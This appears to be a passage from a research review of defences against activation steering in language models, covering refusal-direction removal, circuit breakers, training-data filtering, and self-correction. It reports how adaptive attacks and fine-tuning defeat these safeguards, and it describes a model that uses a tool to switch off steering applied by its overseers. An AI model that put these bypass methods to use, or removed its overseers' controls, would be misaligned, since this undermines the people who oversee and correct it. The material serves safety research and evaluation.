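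A later test of latent adversarial training was less encouraging. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025). One had only ordinary safety training, one was also trained with disturbed token embeddings (the activations that enter the first layer), and one was also trained with disturbed activations at the fourth layer. They computed each version's own refusal direction, removed it, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. They also measured how much of the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests lay along its two main directions.

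| Extra training | Main direction | Second direction | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed fourth layer | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

The researchers expected disturbances inside the model to scatter the refusal signal, but the signal became more concentrated. The version trained with a disturbed fourth layer was somewhat better at withstanding the removal of directions taken from the other versions, but not of its own. Its direction did the most damage to all three versions. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% could be chance, so it is safest to conclude that this training gave no protection against removal of the model's own direction, possibly because the training disturbed a single layer while the test removed the direction at every layer.

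### Spreading refusal out

The shallow-alignment hypothesis holds that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a model might become safer by also learning to refuse later in the answer. Refusal-feature training seems to have taught Llama to do this. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the ordinary Llama opened in a friendly tone and went on to answer. In the examples they print, the Llama with refusal-feature training opened in a similar tone but then declined. There are too few examples to tell how common this is.

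Spreading refusal over more directions helps less than it might seem. Suppose later layers add up the signals along four perpendicular directions and refuse when the total exceeds 1.5. A harmful request with 0.6 along each has a total of 2.4, and removing one direction leaves 1.8, so the model still refuses. But the total is

b₁ · h + b₂ · h + b₃ · h + b₄ · h = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄) · h

which is the projection on a single vector. Removing that vector's direction brings the total to zero. Spreading therefore helps only if separate parts of the network respond to the different directions, so that one can trigger a refusal when another fails. Even then, someone with the weights could look for all of them.

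The results for Llama-2-7B fit the idea that a more scattered signal is harder to remove. The version with the smallest share of its signal along the main direction kept the most refusals, and the one with the largest share kept the fewest. With only three versions, though, that order could easily be a coincidence.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a second barrier for cases where refusal has already failed. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their activations would stop supporting a harmful answer while they were writing it. Let h₀ be the original model's activation at some point in a text and h the trained model's activation at the same point. The training minimises

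max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text

‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text

The penalty on harmful text starts at 1, when the two models are identical, and reaches 0 when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. The other term keeps activations on harmless text where they were. Many training examples contained a harmful answer without the request, because the request would have triggered a refusal. The training should work regardless of what led the model to start a harmful answer, so a model steered to suppress refusal should produce a few words of compliance followed by nonsense.

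In the first tests, safety training cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attacks on activations from 91.2% to 8.7% in Llama-3-8B and from 73.7% to 6.2% in Mistral-7B. The models' scores for conversation and general ability hardly changed.

Stronger attacks soon overcame much of this protection. Zou and colleagues had found that attacks on Llama's token embeddings succeeded 9.6% of the time. A few weeks later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with attacks of this kind. No text attack had succeeded more than 7.5% of the time in the original tests on Llama, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reached 100% on HarmBench by training another model to write prompts specifically against this defence.

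Safety training is also vulnerable to fine-tuning. In the biology experiments by Che and colleagues, circuit breakers lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 70% to 26%, about chance level. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning undid every method that left the model useful.

The training objective may explain some of these failures. It requires new activations for harmful text but doesn't directly require the harmful words to become less likely. If the model produced the same words from activations perpendicular to the original ones, the penalty would still be zero. *Training with Honeypots* (2026), which builds on circuit breakers, warns that a model may learn to shift or obscure its harmful representations while remaining nearly as likely to produce the text.

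Circuit breakers still make many attacks harder. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) says they are somewhat robust to direct changes in activations but make models refuse too often. Zou and colleagues' scores for general ability wouldn't have revealed that problem.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Steering can bring out only what a model has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore removed texts related to biological threats from the training data before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the main training data. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

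The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but taught the filtered models nothing dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues searched for disturbances to activations at five layers that would make a model answer hazardous questions correctly. These worked surprisingly well when the model chose from a list of answers, but not when the researchers scored each answer separately. The disturbances may have improved the model's guessing without restoring any knowledge. A model can easily beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the answers. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the full set of hazardous questions, where chance is 25%. Adding circuit breakers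 to a filtered model made it more resistant to such disturbances.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge. Filtered models used a passage containing the answer almost as well as unfiltered models did. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage.

Filtering is limited as a defense against steering mainly because many kinds of misconduct need no special knowledge. A model that has learned enough about people to write useful email has also learned enough to blackmail one of them. Filtering protects against vectors that would unlock expertise in a narrow field, but it would do little about the effects of emotion or persona vectors.

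### Models that correct themselves

Some models resist steering without any training for it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) asked five models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated subject with a sparse autoencoder feature. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes drifted into the other subject, broke off with words like "wait, that's not right", and started again while the steering was still on. It restarted and did better in 3.8% of nearly 4,900 answers. The four smaller models did so in less than 1% of theirs. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

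They also identified 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B that seemed to be involved in this behaviour. Disabling them cut the share of answers with a repeated attempt by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Disabling random features that were about as active didn't reduce successful corrections. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remains when they are disabled.

The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. It also improved its answer about 95% of the time, while the steered model did so only about half the time. Reading the off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model start over, and steering makes it harder to recover.

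It is less clear why the text improves after a restart. With the steering still on, text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after an equally long ordinary on-topic passage and 8.7 after neither. Having relevant text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model that counteracts the steering vector.

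This self-correction is weak protection for refusal. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards harmful content, and a harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic, so the model would have no mistake to correct unless it treated the harm itself as one. An instruction to notice and correct digressions raised the share of answers in which the model tried again from 7.4% to 31.7%, so a similar instruction about harmful content might be worth testing. Training a model to correct itself may be harder than prompting it to. After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

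### A model that switches steering off

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) let OLMo-2-32B remove a steering vector. The vector was the difference in mean activations between short passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. The model first wrote some text under steering, then received one tool that applied an unexplained "adjustment" and another that cleared it. In later rounds, the steering was on by default, and the researchers counted how often the model cleared it.

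| Steering | Share of rounds in which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | 35% |
| Negative, half strength | 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random vectors | 7% |

The random vectors had the same length, so general disturbance can't explain the difference. But the model could also read the gloomy text it had written under negative steering. In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser found that such text affects a model's later choices even when the model reprocesses the text without steering. The model may have reacted to its words, its activations or both. Berg and Kaiser ran this test on only one model, and they note that none of their results show whether a model experiences anything.

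This behaviour would be a poor defence because the model removed unpleasant steering, and harmful steering can be pleasant. In Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, and a model that behaved like OLMo would usually leave those vectors in place.

### The cost of resisting

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful from hostile steering. A model that resists steering vectors in general might therefore resist a developer's attempt to make it more truthful or keep it close to its usual persona.

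Resistance to steering could also mislead auditors. If they steer a model to stop it recognising tests and it still behaves well, its good behaviour may not depend on recognising tests, or the model may have counteracted the steering vector. Auditors would have to check that the vector had suppressed the model's test-recognition signal in later layers.

Narrow safety training should interfere less with helpful steering. Refusal-feature training protects refusal, and there is no obvious reason it would weaken vectors for other traits, though it could block vectors meant to reduce false refusals. Circuit breakers change the model's activations on harmful text, so a vector or monitoring tool built for the original model may stop working on that text. Developers could measure this interference by applying the same helpful vectors before and after safety training and comparing the effects.

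The developer of a closed model can avoid much of this conflict by leaving the model steerable but letting only its own staff and auditors add vectors. It should also deny the model access to the steering controls, since OLMo used them when it could. If the weights are open, anyone can steer the model in the same ways the developer can.

### What a claim of robustness requires

A developer who says that a model withstands steering should state which attackers the claim covers. For anyone who can change activations, the evidence in this section suggests measuring:

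- attack success after removing refusal directions computed from the finished model, one at a time and several together, since directions from an earlier version can make the model look safer than it is
- attack success with vectors for ordinary traits and random vectors of equal length, with both signs and at every strength that leaves the text coherent
- the same rates under jailbreaks, which made ordinary trait vectors far more dangerous
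- attack success with disturbances optimised against this model and its particular defence
- all of these again after harmless fine-tuning, if users can fine-tune the model
- false refusals, general ability and the effect of helpful vectors

Tests with optimised attacks matter most because results on fixed collections of attacks have been so misleading. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but by adapting their attacks to each one, Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. They used only prompts, and an attacker who can change activations has more options. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, also calls for testing defences that work on activations against attackers who know about the defences and adapt to them.

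Automated attacks aren't enough to test a defence either. On a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues studied, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition together succeeded every time. Evaluators should also check the scoring, because an optimised attack can fool the judge model without getting past the defence.

If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 test requests, its true rate of harmful answers to similar requests could still be about 3%. That estimate applies only to the attacks tried.
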